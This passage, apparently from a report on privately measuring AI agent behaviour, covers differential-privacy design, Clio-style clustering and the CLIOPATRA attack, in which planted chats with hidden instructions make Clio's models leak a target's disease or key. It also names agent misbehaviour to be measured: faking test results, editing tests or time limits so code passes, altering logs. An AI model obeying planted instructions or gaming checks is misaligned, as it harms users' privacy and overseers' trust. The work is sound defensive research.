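Suppose a new version of a model comes out and the organiser wants to know whether the rate has risen from 1% to 1.5%. One group of users has the old version and another group has the new one. By the usual standards, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time if there is none, and should catch a real rise of this size 80% of the time. For a normal distribution, these two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. The number of users needed in each group is

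n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005²

This comes to about 7,700 users per group. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a rise from 1% to 1.25% would take about 28,000 users per group. For the private designs, the calculation also includes the variance of the noise.

| Design, all with ε = 1 | Typical error with 10,000 users | Users needed for an error of 0.10 points | Users per group to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% |
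|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.10 points | 10,000 | 7,700 |
| Central noise | 0.10 points | 10,200 | 7,900 |
| Shuffled reports | 0.20 points | 24,000 | 19,000 |
| Local noise | 0.96 points | 940,000 | 586,000 |

Answering this question would require 1.2 million participants with local noise but only 16,000 with central noise, which a volunteer group could plausibly recruit. These figures are for a single planned comparison. A programme that checks for a rise every week needs a stricter threshold to avoid frequent false alarms, and therefore needs more users.

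### What the guarantee covers

A value of ε means little until the organiser names the privacy unit, which is the data that x contains and x′ lacks in the definition. The unit could be one session, one upload, everything a user sends in a week, or everything a user ever sends. Near and colleagues write in their draft that this choice is in many ways more important to real-world privacy than ε.

Their example is a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single purchase, the noise hides whether that customer bought one latte more or less, but not whether they bought a few or several hundred. The same problem arises for an agent user if the unit is a session. Suppose Ruth has 50 sessions in which her agent sent a client's file to the wrong person. Each session has a guarantee of ε = 1, but the guarantee for all 50 together is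 only ε = 50, which is no protection in practice.

Readers can easily misunderstand which unit a privacy guarantee covers, as Google's Recorder system shows. In their announcement, Lagzdin and Ramage describe the published figure as having "user-level ε = 1". In the accompanying paper, Cheu and colleagues apply the guarantee to each upload. Both can be true if each phone uploads only once in the period the figure covers. If a phone uploaded ten times, the limit for its owner could be as weak as ε = 10.

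Cheu and colleagues warn that anyone who wants a guarantee for each user and week must pay careful attention to when devices upload. The announcement does not mention such a schedule. Google plans to fix this by putting a lasting identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload, so that the protected program can gather each user's uploads before limiting that user's contribution.

Google has had to clarify before what unit a privacy guarantee protects. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a collection of published settings by Ted, a privacy consultant, describes a study of urban mobility based on Google data, with ε = 0.66. The guarantee covered only whether a user made a trip between two particular areas in a given week, so someone who travelled widely had many separate guarantees. Readers could have taken it as a single guarantee for each user, and the researchers published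 a clarification after others pointed this out.

As Ted notes, "user" can mean a device, an account or a household, and a person with two accounts may get weaker protection than the stated ε. Such cases will be common among agent users, because many have one computer at home and another at work. If 30 programmers at one firm join the pool, each has a guarantee of ε = 1, but a fact about the whole firm, such as whether all its agents skip tests, has only the weaker guarantee of ε = 30.

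For pooled measurement, the best unit of privacy is probably everything a user contributes over a stated period, with all of that user's devices treated as one identity. The organiser then has to limit how much each user can contribute in that period.

### Limiting each user's contribution

If each user reports a single yes or no, no user can change the count by more than one. An organiser who wants to count sessions instead has to limit how many each user can contribute, and the noise grows with that limit. If the limit is L sessions per user, the standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 × L/ε.

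Suppose the 10,000 users have 200,000 sessions in total, and the behaviour occurs in 200 of them. Of these users, 120 have one case each, 20 have two and one has 40. With a limit of 50 flagged sessions per user and ε = 1, the noise is about 71 cases. With a limit of 2, it is about 3, but the aggregator no longer counts every case. The results would be as follows.

| Most flagged sessions counted per user | Cases counted out of 200 | Noise | Typical total error |
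|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 1.4 | 59 |
| 2 | 162 | 3 | 38 |
| 15 | 175 | 21 | 33 |
| 50 | 200 | 71 | 71 |

A limit of 15 has the smallest total error here, but 2 may be the better choice. The organiser knows the size of the noise and can publish it, but the undercount depends on how the cases are spread across users, which nobody can see. If the limit is 2, the organiser should state next to the published result that it counts at most two cases per user, or readers will take 162 as an estimate of all cases.

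If the behaviour mostly affects heavy users, a low limit will hide much of it and may also hide changes in it. For example, if a new model doubled the cases for the user with 40 and changed nothing else, the true total would rise from 200 to 240, but the count with a limit of 2 would stay at 162.

Reporting on one randomly chosen session per user avoids this undercount but throws away most of the data. If each user had 20 sessions, the 10,000 chosen sessions would contain about 10 of the 200 cases. The aggregator could multiply by 20 to estimate the total, but the estimate would typically be off by about 69, almost entirely because the sample contains so few cases.

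Google's system sets such limits at the 83rd percentile of contributions. As Cheu and colleagues explain, it estimates the percentile from a random subset of the uploads and calculates the published result from the rest, so the tuning does not weaken the guarantee. This would fail for a rare behaviour. If about 99% of users have no flagged sessions, the 83rd percentile is zero, and a limit of zero would remove every case. The organiser would have to set the limit in advance, perhaps after looking at sessions that volunteers have shared.

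The total number of sessions also depends on individual users, so publishing it requires its own limit, its own noise and a share of the privacy budget. An error of a few hundred sessions in 200,000 hardly matters.

### Publishing every week

If Ruth stays in the pool for a year, her answers are included in 52 weekly totals. The simplest way to keep her total privacy loss at ε = 1 is to give each week 1/52 of the privacy budget. The noise in each weekly total then has a standard deviation of 52 × 1.4, or about 74 users, while the true count is only 100. The published number would often be below 20 or above 180 in weeks when nothing had changed. With local noise, the error would be about 5,200 users in a pool of 10,000, which is too large to be useful.

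Adding up the budgets in this way assumes that every week's noise happens to reveal as much about Ruth as it possibly could. In reality, the noise sometimes makes her participation look more likely and sometimes less, and much of this cancels out. A formula that Cheu, Smith and colleagues quote takes this into account. If each of T releases has a guarantee of ε, the total is at most

ε(e^ε − 1)T + ε√(2T × ln(1/δ))

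For small ε, the second part dominates, and it grows with the square root of the number of releases. With δ at one in a million, each week's ε can be about 0.025 instead of 0.019, which reduces the noise from 74 to about 56 users.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, does better still. Suppose an observer already knows everyone else's answers and wants to know whether Ruth took part. If each weekly total has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the observer's best strategy is to average the 52 totals, which reduces the noise by a factor of √52, or 7.2. The 52 totals therefore reveal as much as a single total with noise of standard deviation σ/7.2. A single total needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4.2 users for ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, so each weekly total needs about 30.

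| Totals published per year | Laplace noise in each, with budgets simply added (users) | Gaussian noise in each (users) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 17 | 15 |
| 52 | 74 | 30 |

Gaussian noise is worse for a few releases a year and better from about nine. Near and colleagues likewise see little benefit in variants of differential privacy for a small number of statistics, but a significant benefit for many. They recommend tracking privacy loss in a variant designed for Gaussian noise, such as zero-concentrated differential privacy, and converting to ε and δ only at the end to make comparison easier. The same privacy loss can convert to ε = 1.45 or ε = 4.39, depending on which δ the analyst picks, so the organiser should also publish the figures from before the conversion.

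Even noise of 30 users is three times the sampling error. Publishing monthly would halve the noise. A larger programme, with 520,000 users, could ask a different 10,000 each week. Each user would then report once a year, with the full ε = 1 for that report, and the weekly noise would be 1.4 users.

Many organisations instead start a new privacy budget every day, week or month. According to Ted, Google's reports on mobility during the Covid-19 pandemic used ε = 2.64 per user per day. LinkedIn lets marketers query data about its members at ε = 0.15 per query, up to a monthly total of ε = 34.9 per analyst. Microsoft appears to have a general policy of ε = 4 per user over six months when it trains machine-learning models with differential privacy.

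Guarantees for different periods are hard to compare. Ted compares a system with ε = 0.2 per day to one with ε = 3 per month. The first better protects what someone did on a single day. But its daily values add up to 6 over 30 days, so the second better protects a month-long habit, at least when privacy loss is counted by simple addition. For agents, a fact about one bad session needs only short-term protection, but the fact that someone's employer has banned a certain agent may show up in every weekly report. A yearly budget is safer for questions that could reveal something lasting.

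Asking several questions uses up the privacy budget in the same way. If a programme asks ten questions once a year and divides ε = 1 equally among them, each total has Laplace noise of 14 users. That is slightly more than the sampling error, so most programmes of this size should probably ask a handful of questions, not dozens.

### Small groups and rare severe events

Central noise with ε = 1 is 1.4 users whether the group has 100 users or 100,000, so it matters more in small groups. At a true rate of 1%, the noise is as large as the sampling error in a group of about 200 users. Both are then 0.7 percentage points, so the estimate would be nearly useless even without the noise. In a group of 50, the noise is twice the sampling error.

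An organiser comparing agents would therefore run out of users before the noise became the main problem. Detecting a half-point difference takes about 7,900 users per agent, or nearly 80,000 for ten agents. If each user belongs to only one group, every group can use the full privacy budget, because adding Ruth changes only one of the totals. If she uses three agents and is counted in three groups, each total needs three times as much noise to give her the same guarantee.

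Small groups also produce negative totals. Replacing these with zero makes the results too high, a bias Near and colleagues warn about. If the true count is zero and ε = 1, the replacement adds half a user on average. Across 60 empty categories, it would add about 30 nonexistent users. The organiser should publish the negative numbers with an explanation.

Severe events are harder to measure because they are rare everywhere. Suppose that each week an agent deletes important files for one user in 10,000. A pool of 10,000 users would contain one case on average, but more than a third of the time it would contain none. With ε = 1, a published total of 2 could easily come from zero, one or three real cases. If there are no real cases, the noise pushes the total above 3 about 2.5% of the time, so an organiser might start paying attention at a total of 4.

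To estimate this rate with a standard error of one-third of its value, a study would need 90,000 users without noise, about 107,000 with central noise and more than 800 million with local noise. At such low rates, users would also have to confirm the judge's flags before their devices reported them.

A small programme would do better to ask about a longer period. Each device could record whether the event had happened in the past year and send one report in December. If the risk is the same for everyone, about 52 of the 10,000 users would have had the event, with a sampling error of 7 and noise of 1.4. This would give a fairly good estimate of the yearly rate, but only in December, and it would not show whether the events had all followed one bad update in March.

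### How practitioners choose ε

The value of ε limits how much an observer can learn about one user's answer. The following table shows how confident an observer could become that Ruth's answer was yes, starting from 50% or 1%, and the noise in a count of 10,000 users.

| ε | From 50% to at most | From 1% to at most | Central noise (users) | Local noise (users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 14 | 1,000 |
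| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 1.4 | 96 |
| 4 | 98% | 36% | 0.35 | 14 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 0.14 | 0.7 |

With central noise, there is hardly any reason to set ε above 1 for one count, because the sampling error, at 10 users, is already much larger than the noise. With local noise, raising ε from 1 to 4 makes the noise seven times smaller, so a higher ε is much more tempting. Ted lists local ε values at Apple between 2 and 16 per user per day. At ε = 10, a device answering a yes-or-no question would send a false answer about once in 22,000 reports, which gives its owner almost no more protection than always sending the true answer.

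A large local ε can still be reasonable if something else protects the reports. Google finds new words for its Gboard keyboard with a local ε of 10, which corresponds to a central ε of 0.32 according to Ted's list. Both figures cover a single word, and a user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days.

*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) describes three tiers of epsilon that Google researchers have proposed. Values up to 1 give strong guarantees, values up to 10 are a practical compromise, and higher values leave people highly vulnerable. The researchers mainly recommend the middle tier, but they have machine learning in mind, where noise reduces accuracy far more than it does in a simple count.

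Critics think many of the ε values in use are too large to provide meaningful privacy. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) mentions an ε of 17.14 for a file from the 2020 US census. It quotes Cynthia Dwork and other developers of differential privacy, who warn that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre". An organisation that sets ε very high can truthfully say it uses differential privacy while guaranteeing almost no protection.

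Defenders of larger values reply that the guarantee assumes an extremely well-informed attacker. The 73% in the table applies to an attacker who knows every user's answer except Ruth's. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* cites Lowy and colleagues, who argue that this is unrealistic and that values of 7 or more can protect adequately against existing attacks. That may well be true today, but a published total stays public, and later attackers may have better methods or more background information. An attacker can also sometimes arrange to know every answer but one, as in the fake-report attacks on shufflers and servers.

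Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues instead that ε is hard to choose because privacy risks are hard to estimate, and that a method without such a number has the same difficulty but hides it. The same ε can also mean different things for different questions. Suppose a device uses randomised response to report someone's favourite emoji out of 3,790. With ε = ln 3, it would send a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. To send the right one 75% of the time, it would need an ε of about 9.3, which sounds alarming but still leaves a one-in-four chance that the answer is false.

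This is a good reason not to reject a large ε automatically, but it doesn't help a pooled count of agent behaviour. With only two possible answers, an ε of 9.3 means that the device reports the true answer more than 99.99% of the time.

Cyffers also warns that once people compete to report a small ε, they will find ways to shrink the number without improving privacy. A pooled programme could do this by protecting sessions instead of users, or by using data to choose the contribution limit without counting that use in ε. Projects can also understate ε by mistake. Ted's list includes an energy-data project that drew a random 12.4% of its records, which strengthens the guarantee. The project multiplied its original ε of 6.8 by the sampling rate and reported 0.843. The correct formula, ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)), gives 4.72.

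Outsiders can catch such errors only if the organisation publishes the details. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies disclose too little about their settings and use a wider range of ε than academic researchers do. In 2019, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public register where organisations would record their choices. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes a working version that started with 21 deployments. An organiser can use it to see what others chose for similar data, but an entry does not show that the choice was a good one, and OpenDP grades entries only by how much they disclose.

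*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) points out that a privacy guarantee depends on the privacy unit and where the noise is added, as well as on ε. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) disagreed about whether the general public needs to see ε, but most thought that everyone should be told the unit. For technical readers, a pooled programme should publish ε, δ, the unit, the period, the contribution limit and the accounting method.

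Volunteers deciding whether to join need a shorter explanation of the privacy guarantee. With a yearly budget of ε = 1 per user, the consent form could say, "If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that your agent showed a particular behaviour, all the results we publish in a year can raise that to at most about 3%."

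## Finding behaviours nobody listed in advance

All these calculations assume that the organiser already knows what to ask, but agents do things that few people would think to ask about. A study that asked only about unrun tests, for example, would have missed that a model in Williams and colleagues' study used its browser tool as a calculator.

In an open search, software clusters similar sessions and a person looks through the clusters for anything unexpected. The best-documented tool for this is Clio (now Anthropic Insights), which the outside groups used in the 2026 pilot.

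### How Clio searches

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with six main steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
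3. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters around k central points.
4. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
6. A model checks each description for private details, and the software removes the clusters that fail.

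Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to "writing a dark comedy".

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats they had generated in several languages, with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed.

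The 94% figure applies only to topics. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that a small cluster can combine several behaviours. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. That share is probably higher for long agent sessions.

The question in step 1 also limits what the search can find. If the question is what the user wanted, a session in which the agent invented a test result will end up in a cluster about, say, repairing web pages, and the description won't mention the invented result. A researcher looking for misbehaviour has to ask about it in general terms, such as "Did the agent do anything the user would probably object to?"

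### Why Clio has no formal guarantee

Clio protects privacy through the instructions in steps 1 and 5, the minimum size in step 4 and the check in step 6. When Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. But they acknowledge that differential privacy is hard to apply to a system that produces rich descriptions.

Differential privacy requires any output to be almost as likely without Ruth's session as with it. An organiser can calculate both probabilities for a noisy count, but nobody can do so for a sentence written by a language model. Ruth's session might lift a cluster over the minimum size, or it might contain an odd detail that the model copies into the description. Clio relies on the model to follow its instructions, and a later version of the model might follow them less well.

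*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested simpler protections by hiding marked strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic chats. When the cluster summaries quoted examples, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained a marked string leaked at least one. A minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and a filter for such strings stopped every leak, but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The filter's patterns matched the strings Mehta had planted, so this result is weak evidence of how well the protections work on private details in other forms, such as a description of someone's job and town.

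### The CLIOPATRA attack

Mehta's test had no attacker. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied what a hostile outsider could do by adding conversations to the data. They attacked a local copy of Clio that they had built, not Anthropic's own system. They mixed a synthetic medical chat with 1,000 real chats from WildChat and tried to find out which of 47 diseases its invented author had, given that person's age, gender and one symptom.

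The attacker planted chats that resembled the target's and contained hidden instructions for the models inside Clio. If the attack worked, the planted chats and the target's chat formed a cluster, and its published description named the disease. The minimum cluster size did not prevent this, because planted chats counted towards it. With a minimum of 50, a cluster could consist of 49 planted chats and one real one.

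Annamalai and colleagues repeated this for 100 targets, using four families of models to run the copy. An attacker who guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone would have been right 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy | Right answers, using a text search of the descriptions | Right answers, using an AI model to read them | Targets for which a cautious attacker named a disease | Precision of the cautious attacker |
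|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The cautious attacker named a disease only when a description revealed one. Its results are the most worrying because it could tell which answers to trust. With Gemma, LLaMA and Claude, all 56 diseases it named were correct.

The attack became much less effective in larger collections, where the planted chats were less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target. With Claude models, the cautious attacker, who knew five symptoms, exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Precision remained 100%, though at the largest size this was based on only two targets.

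Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's final privacy check out of the main experiment and tested it separately on 163 clusters that had revealed a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, often on the grounds that age, gender and common symptoms don't identify anyone. A human reviewer would probably have noticed many of these cluster descriptions. But a stealthier version of the attack hid the disease in a harmless-looking sentence, and with Claude models it exposed 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the original version.

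The method also worked on coding requests, recovering a secret access key from 56 of 100 synthetic chats in which a user asked for an app. This test was rather favourable to the attacker, since the users insisted that the key appear exactly as written. Still, agent transcripts often contain keys, so the risk is relevant to any open search of them.

### The dispute over planted chats

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what it would gain. The company announces the dates a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be picked in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic, form a tight cluster, and get past automated and human review.

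Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot gave outside researchers, and perhaps people they know, advance knowledge of a study's design. The privacy audit did not consider an attacker who had this knowledge and could also plant chats. They think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions, and they cite an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors do this routinely. When they reported the weakness, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that this will be enough without a formal guarantee.

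Random sampling seems to me the strongest part of Anthropic's case.

Suppose the company analyses one conversation in 1,000. An attacker would have to send about 49,000 planted chats to get 49 into the sample. The target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, however many chats the attacker sent. This makes the attack a poor way to spy on one chosen person. It might suit someone willing to expose any of thousands of people, but Annamalai and colleagues have not tested that version.

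A volunteer pool would be much easier to attack than Anthropic's Clio. It might analyse every session from a few thousand users, and it should publish its questions in advance, so an attacker would know which sessions would be analysed and when. A pool that published Clio-style descriptions would therefore need stronger protection than Anthropic does.

### How Urania adds a guarantee

Researchers at Google built such protection into a system called Urania. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe how it works:

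1. A model summarises each conversation in one sentence, and software turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A private clustering algorithm chooses the central points, adding enough noise to hide the influence of any one conversation. Each conversation then joins the cluster with the nearest centre, but the system never publishes who belongs where.
3. The software counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.
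4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The private clustering has a privacy budget of ε_c, the cluster sizes ε_size and the keyword counts ε_hist. Ruth's conversation can influence all three results, and an observer can combine the evidence from them. Leaving δ aside, her conversation makes any set of centres at most e^ε_c times as likely, any set of sizes at most e^ε_size times as likely, and any set of keyword counts at most e^ε_hist times as likely. Multiplying these factors adds the exponents, so the guarantee for the whole system is

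ε = ε_c + ε_hist + ε_size

Adding clusters doesn't use more of the privacy budget, because Ruth's conversation belongs to only one of them. Step 5 uses none of the budget, because the model receives only keywords that would already be safe to publish. The keyword list also uses none if it comes from public data, but a list drawn from the private conversations needs its own share.

This design blocks both parts of the CLIOPATRA attack. Hidden instructions can't reach the model that writes the description, because a planted chat can contribute only words from the list. Filling a cluster with planted chats doesn't help the attacker much either, because the noise must hide one conversation even from someone who wrote all the others.

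How well this works depends on ε. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of the possible diseases. With Claude models, the cautious attacker's precision fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25. With Qwen models, precision was still 100% at ε = 50. ε values of 25 and 50 are far too large for a meaningful guarantee, and they were chosen mainly for comparison with Clio's final check.

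### What the noise does to the descriptions

Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on a public collection of chats, and measured how many of Clio's topics Urania also found. Without noise, Urania found 91% of them. The totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| ε_c | ε_hist | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
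| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting has a total ε of 5, well above the ε = 1 at which a simple count still works well. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the private clustering, which placed some centres so badly that no conversation was assigned to them.

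In one test, AI judges preferred Urania's surviving descriptions to the non-private ones in 62–70% of comparisons. Knop and Liu (2025) suggest in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that relying on common keywords made Urania's descriptions more concise. But when an AI judge scored the descriptions separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private system filed this under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", which is too broad to help an analyst looking for unexpected behaviour.

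Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so it is weaker for anyone who contributes several conversations. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

### Google's study of image requests

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, which Google published in November 2026, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Gemini to create or edit images. They first used it to suggest categories, and settled on five, including marketing and education. They then sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters within these categories, dropping any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, a model answered 21 fixed yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to change the background.

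The total privacy budget was at most ε = 0.04 per conversation, so a user with 25 conversations has a combined limit of ε = 1. Such a small value is practical partly because results from 2.1 million conversations remain useful even with a lot of noise added. Random sampling also helps, since an observer can't tell whether the sample included a given conversation. If Google had sampled 1% of conversations, for example, an analysis with ε = 1.6 on the sample would have given each conversation a guarantee of about ε = 0.04. A volunteer pool with 10,000 users would have too little data left after discarding 99% of it.

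Nearly 80% of the requests in the social media category involved people, and users there started again with a full new prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. Nobody could check the model's labels against the conversations, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat their results as rough indications. They also analysed only text, so they could see what people asked for but not the images they received. A study of agents would need to include the agent's actions.

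### Starting from named categories

Urania draws its clusters from the data, so a cluster found in March may have no counterpart in April. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) avoids this by fixing a list of concepts beforehand, using public data or a separate set of records. In the main experiments, each record divides one point among up to three concepts. The software adds up the points for each concept, adds noise to the totals and publishes the ten concepts with the highest results. A model turns this "semantic plan" into prose, and a program rejects any draft containing claims the plan doesn't support.

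Razeghi's system can also protect whole users by adding up all of a user's points and scaling them down if the total exceeds a contribution limit. The fixed list makes results from different months comparable, but the system can't discover a concept that isn't on it. It can also miss listed concepts, since a test concept that Razeghi added to a small number of records rarely appeared in the published plan.

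The system in *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer and works out which attributes it needs, such as the user's task or the type of solution. A model proposes categories from the private records, and the system keeps those that enough records share. A second model, which doesn't see the records, then uses its general knowledge to suggest categories that seem to be missing. The system sorts the records into the combined categories and releases a synthetic table of invented rows with approximately the same statistics as the real ones.

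At ε = 1 on WildChat, an AI model using SHIP's table answered 63% of factual questions about the data correctly, compared with 6% using Urania's output. The comparison favours SHIP, because it is designed to answer such questions, while Urania is for exploration. The scores are also somewhat erratic, since SHIP did worse at ε = 5 (53%) than at ε = 1 despite the larger privacy budget.

When Chen and colleagues used SHIP to find the order in which conversations moved between topics, it missed most of the longer sequences because few conversations followed exactly the same one. This could be a problem for measuring agent behaviour, which often consists of a sequence, such as a failed test, an edit to the test and a report of success.

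### Why rare behaviours disappear

Suppose a model labels Ruth's session "agent emailed the payroll file to a supplier", and nobody else's session gets that label. Publishing the label, even without a count, would reveal that somebody's agent did this. A private system must therefore keep the probability of publishing a label found in only one session to at most about δ, such as one in a million.

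SHIP enforces this by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the number of records that share a label. It publishes the label only if the result is above

1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ, about 4.75 when δ is one in a million. If each user contributes one label and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.2 users, as for a single total with ε = 1, the threshold is about 21 users. A behaviour that 30 users encountered would appear in 98% of analyses, but one that 10 users encountered would appear in only about 0.5%.

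SHIP divides its discovery budget among all the attributes and levels of detail. With four attributes and three levels, the noise would be about 3.5 times as large, and the threshold would rise to nearly 80 users. In a pool of 10,000, a behaviour affecting fewer than about 0.8% of users would probably go unnoticed.

A behaviour named in advance needs no threshold. With noise of 1.4 users, 10 cases would usually be reported as between 7 and 13. The second model in SHIP therefore names categories without looking at the data. This helps with rare behaviours that a model can guess, but not with those that nobody expects.

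Even without noise, clustering can also miss rare behaviours. A behaviour in 0.1% of 10,000 sessions occurs in just 10 sessions. If clusters average 150 sessions, those 10 would make up only 7% of an average-sized cluster even if they all landed in the same one, and the description would probably be about the rest. Noise in Urania's keyword counts would make the behaviour even harder to find. With ε_hist = 1, the noise in each count is about 7, and the largest of 200 such random numbers is typically about 25, so a keyword that fits 10 sessions could easily lose its place to one that fits none.

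### Searching among volunteers, then counting in the pool

Better algorithms may lower these thresholds, but no private system can reliably publish something it learned from one or two people. An organiser can work around this limit by searching for unlisted behaviours among volunteers who let researchers read their sessions, then counting those behaviours privately across the whole pool.

Suppose some agents raise a test's time limit until slow code passes, and nobody has thought to look for this.

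1. The organiser recruits 200 volunteers, who share 6,300 sessions between them. They know that researchers will read the sessions and that this stage has no formal privacy guarantee.
2. A Clio-like tool groups the sessions by what the agent did that a user might object to. Researchers read the unusual clusters, including the very small ones, and notice several sessions with altered time limits.
3. They write a definition, test a judge on the volunteers' sessions and publish the question.
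4. Each device in the pool of 10,000 applies the judge to one randomly chosen session. If the judge flags it, the owner confirms or rejects the flag before the device reports.
5. The aggregator adds up the reports, adds noise and publishes the total.

If the behaviour occurs in one session in 1,000, the 6,300 sessions have a 95% chance of containing at least three cases, enough for a careful reader to notice a pattern. About 3,000 sessions would give a 95% chance of at least one case. If a few users account for most cases, the organiser needs more volunteers, not just more sessions from each.

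The researchers should publish only a general definition of the behaviour, not the clusters from the search. An attacker who planted chats among the volunteers' sessions would then have no cluster descriptions to read. The researchers should also not publish the share of volunteers' sessions with the behaviour as an estimate of its rate, because volunteers may be unusual and a search tends to pick out behaviours that happened to be common in the sessions it covered.

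The volunteers should not be in the pool that answers the new question. The question was based partly on their sessions, so the formal guarantee would not cover everything the programme had revealed about them. Razeghi kept the two groups of users separate in the experiments on user-level privacy. With separate groups, the search uses none of the pool's privacy budget, and each new question uses only the budget needed for its count.

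Parts of this plan have precedents. Tucker-Ray and colleagues discovered categories before asking fixed questions, and Anthropic suggests using open clusters to understand what each fixed category contains. But Google ran both stages on its own users' conversations and could not read any of them. An organiser who read the volunteers' sessions could check that a cluster matches its description.

The search's main weakness is that it can find only what happens to volunteers. People who work with medical files or a bank's code will rarely share whole sessions, and their agents may go wrong in ways that never occur in a hobby project. The pool could partly make up for this by also asking whether the agent did anything the user would object to that is not on the list. The answer would not reveal what had happened, and a judge would make many mistakes on such a vague question. But if the share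 of yes answers rose from 1% to 3% while the judge and the mix of agents stayed the same, the organiser would have good reason to search again. The devices could then ask the owners of those sessions whether they would show one to a researcher, and even a few sessions might be enough to write the next question.

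## Guarding against false reports and gaming

The errors discussed so far are unintentional, such as a judge misreading a session. But a published rate of misbehaviour could drive away a company's customers, so some people will have reasons to distort it. A rival might send false reports about a competitor's agent. An enthusiast could answer no for a favourite model whatever the judge finds, and a critic of AI could always answer yes. If the organiser pays participants, some may open ten accounts to collect ten payments, even though nine of the accounts have no real sessions. The measured provider has the most to lose, and it doesn't need fake users because it controls the agent. The agent can also affect the result by altering the log or influencing the judge.

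Privacy makes cheating harder to find. In an ordinary study, someone who doubts an answer can ask for the transcript behind it, but in a pool that uses two servers or a shuffler, nobody can tell who sent it. The organiser might still notice 100 accounts that joined on the same night from the same network. If they joined one by one over six months, they would look like any other volunteers.

### What 100 false reports do to a rate

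Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 users in the pool are fake and always report yes, and that the true rate is 1%. The 9,900 honest users have 99 cases. With central noise, each false report adds one to the total, so the total is about 199 and the published rate is about 2% instead of 1%.

Randomised response makes false reports count for more. A fake device skips the random flip and always sends yes. The aggregator can't tell, so it applies the usual correction to every report, subtracting q and dividing by p − q. One certain yes therefore adds

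(1 − q) / (p − q) = e^ε / (e^ε − 1)

users to the estimate, and one certain no subtracts 1/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1, a false yes counts as 1.58 users. At ε = 0.1, it counts as 10.5.

| Design | Rate if the 100 fakes always send yes | Rate if they always send no | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central noise, ε = 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.01 points |
| Shuffled reports, ε = 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.18 points |
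| Local noise, ε = 1 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.96 points |
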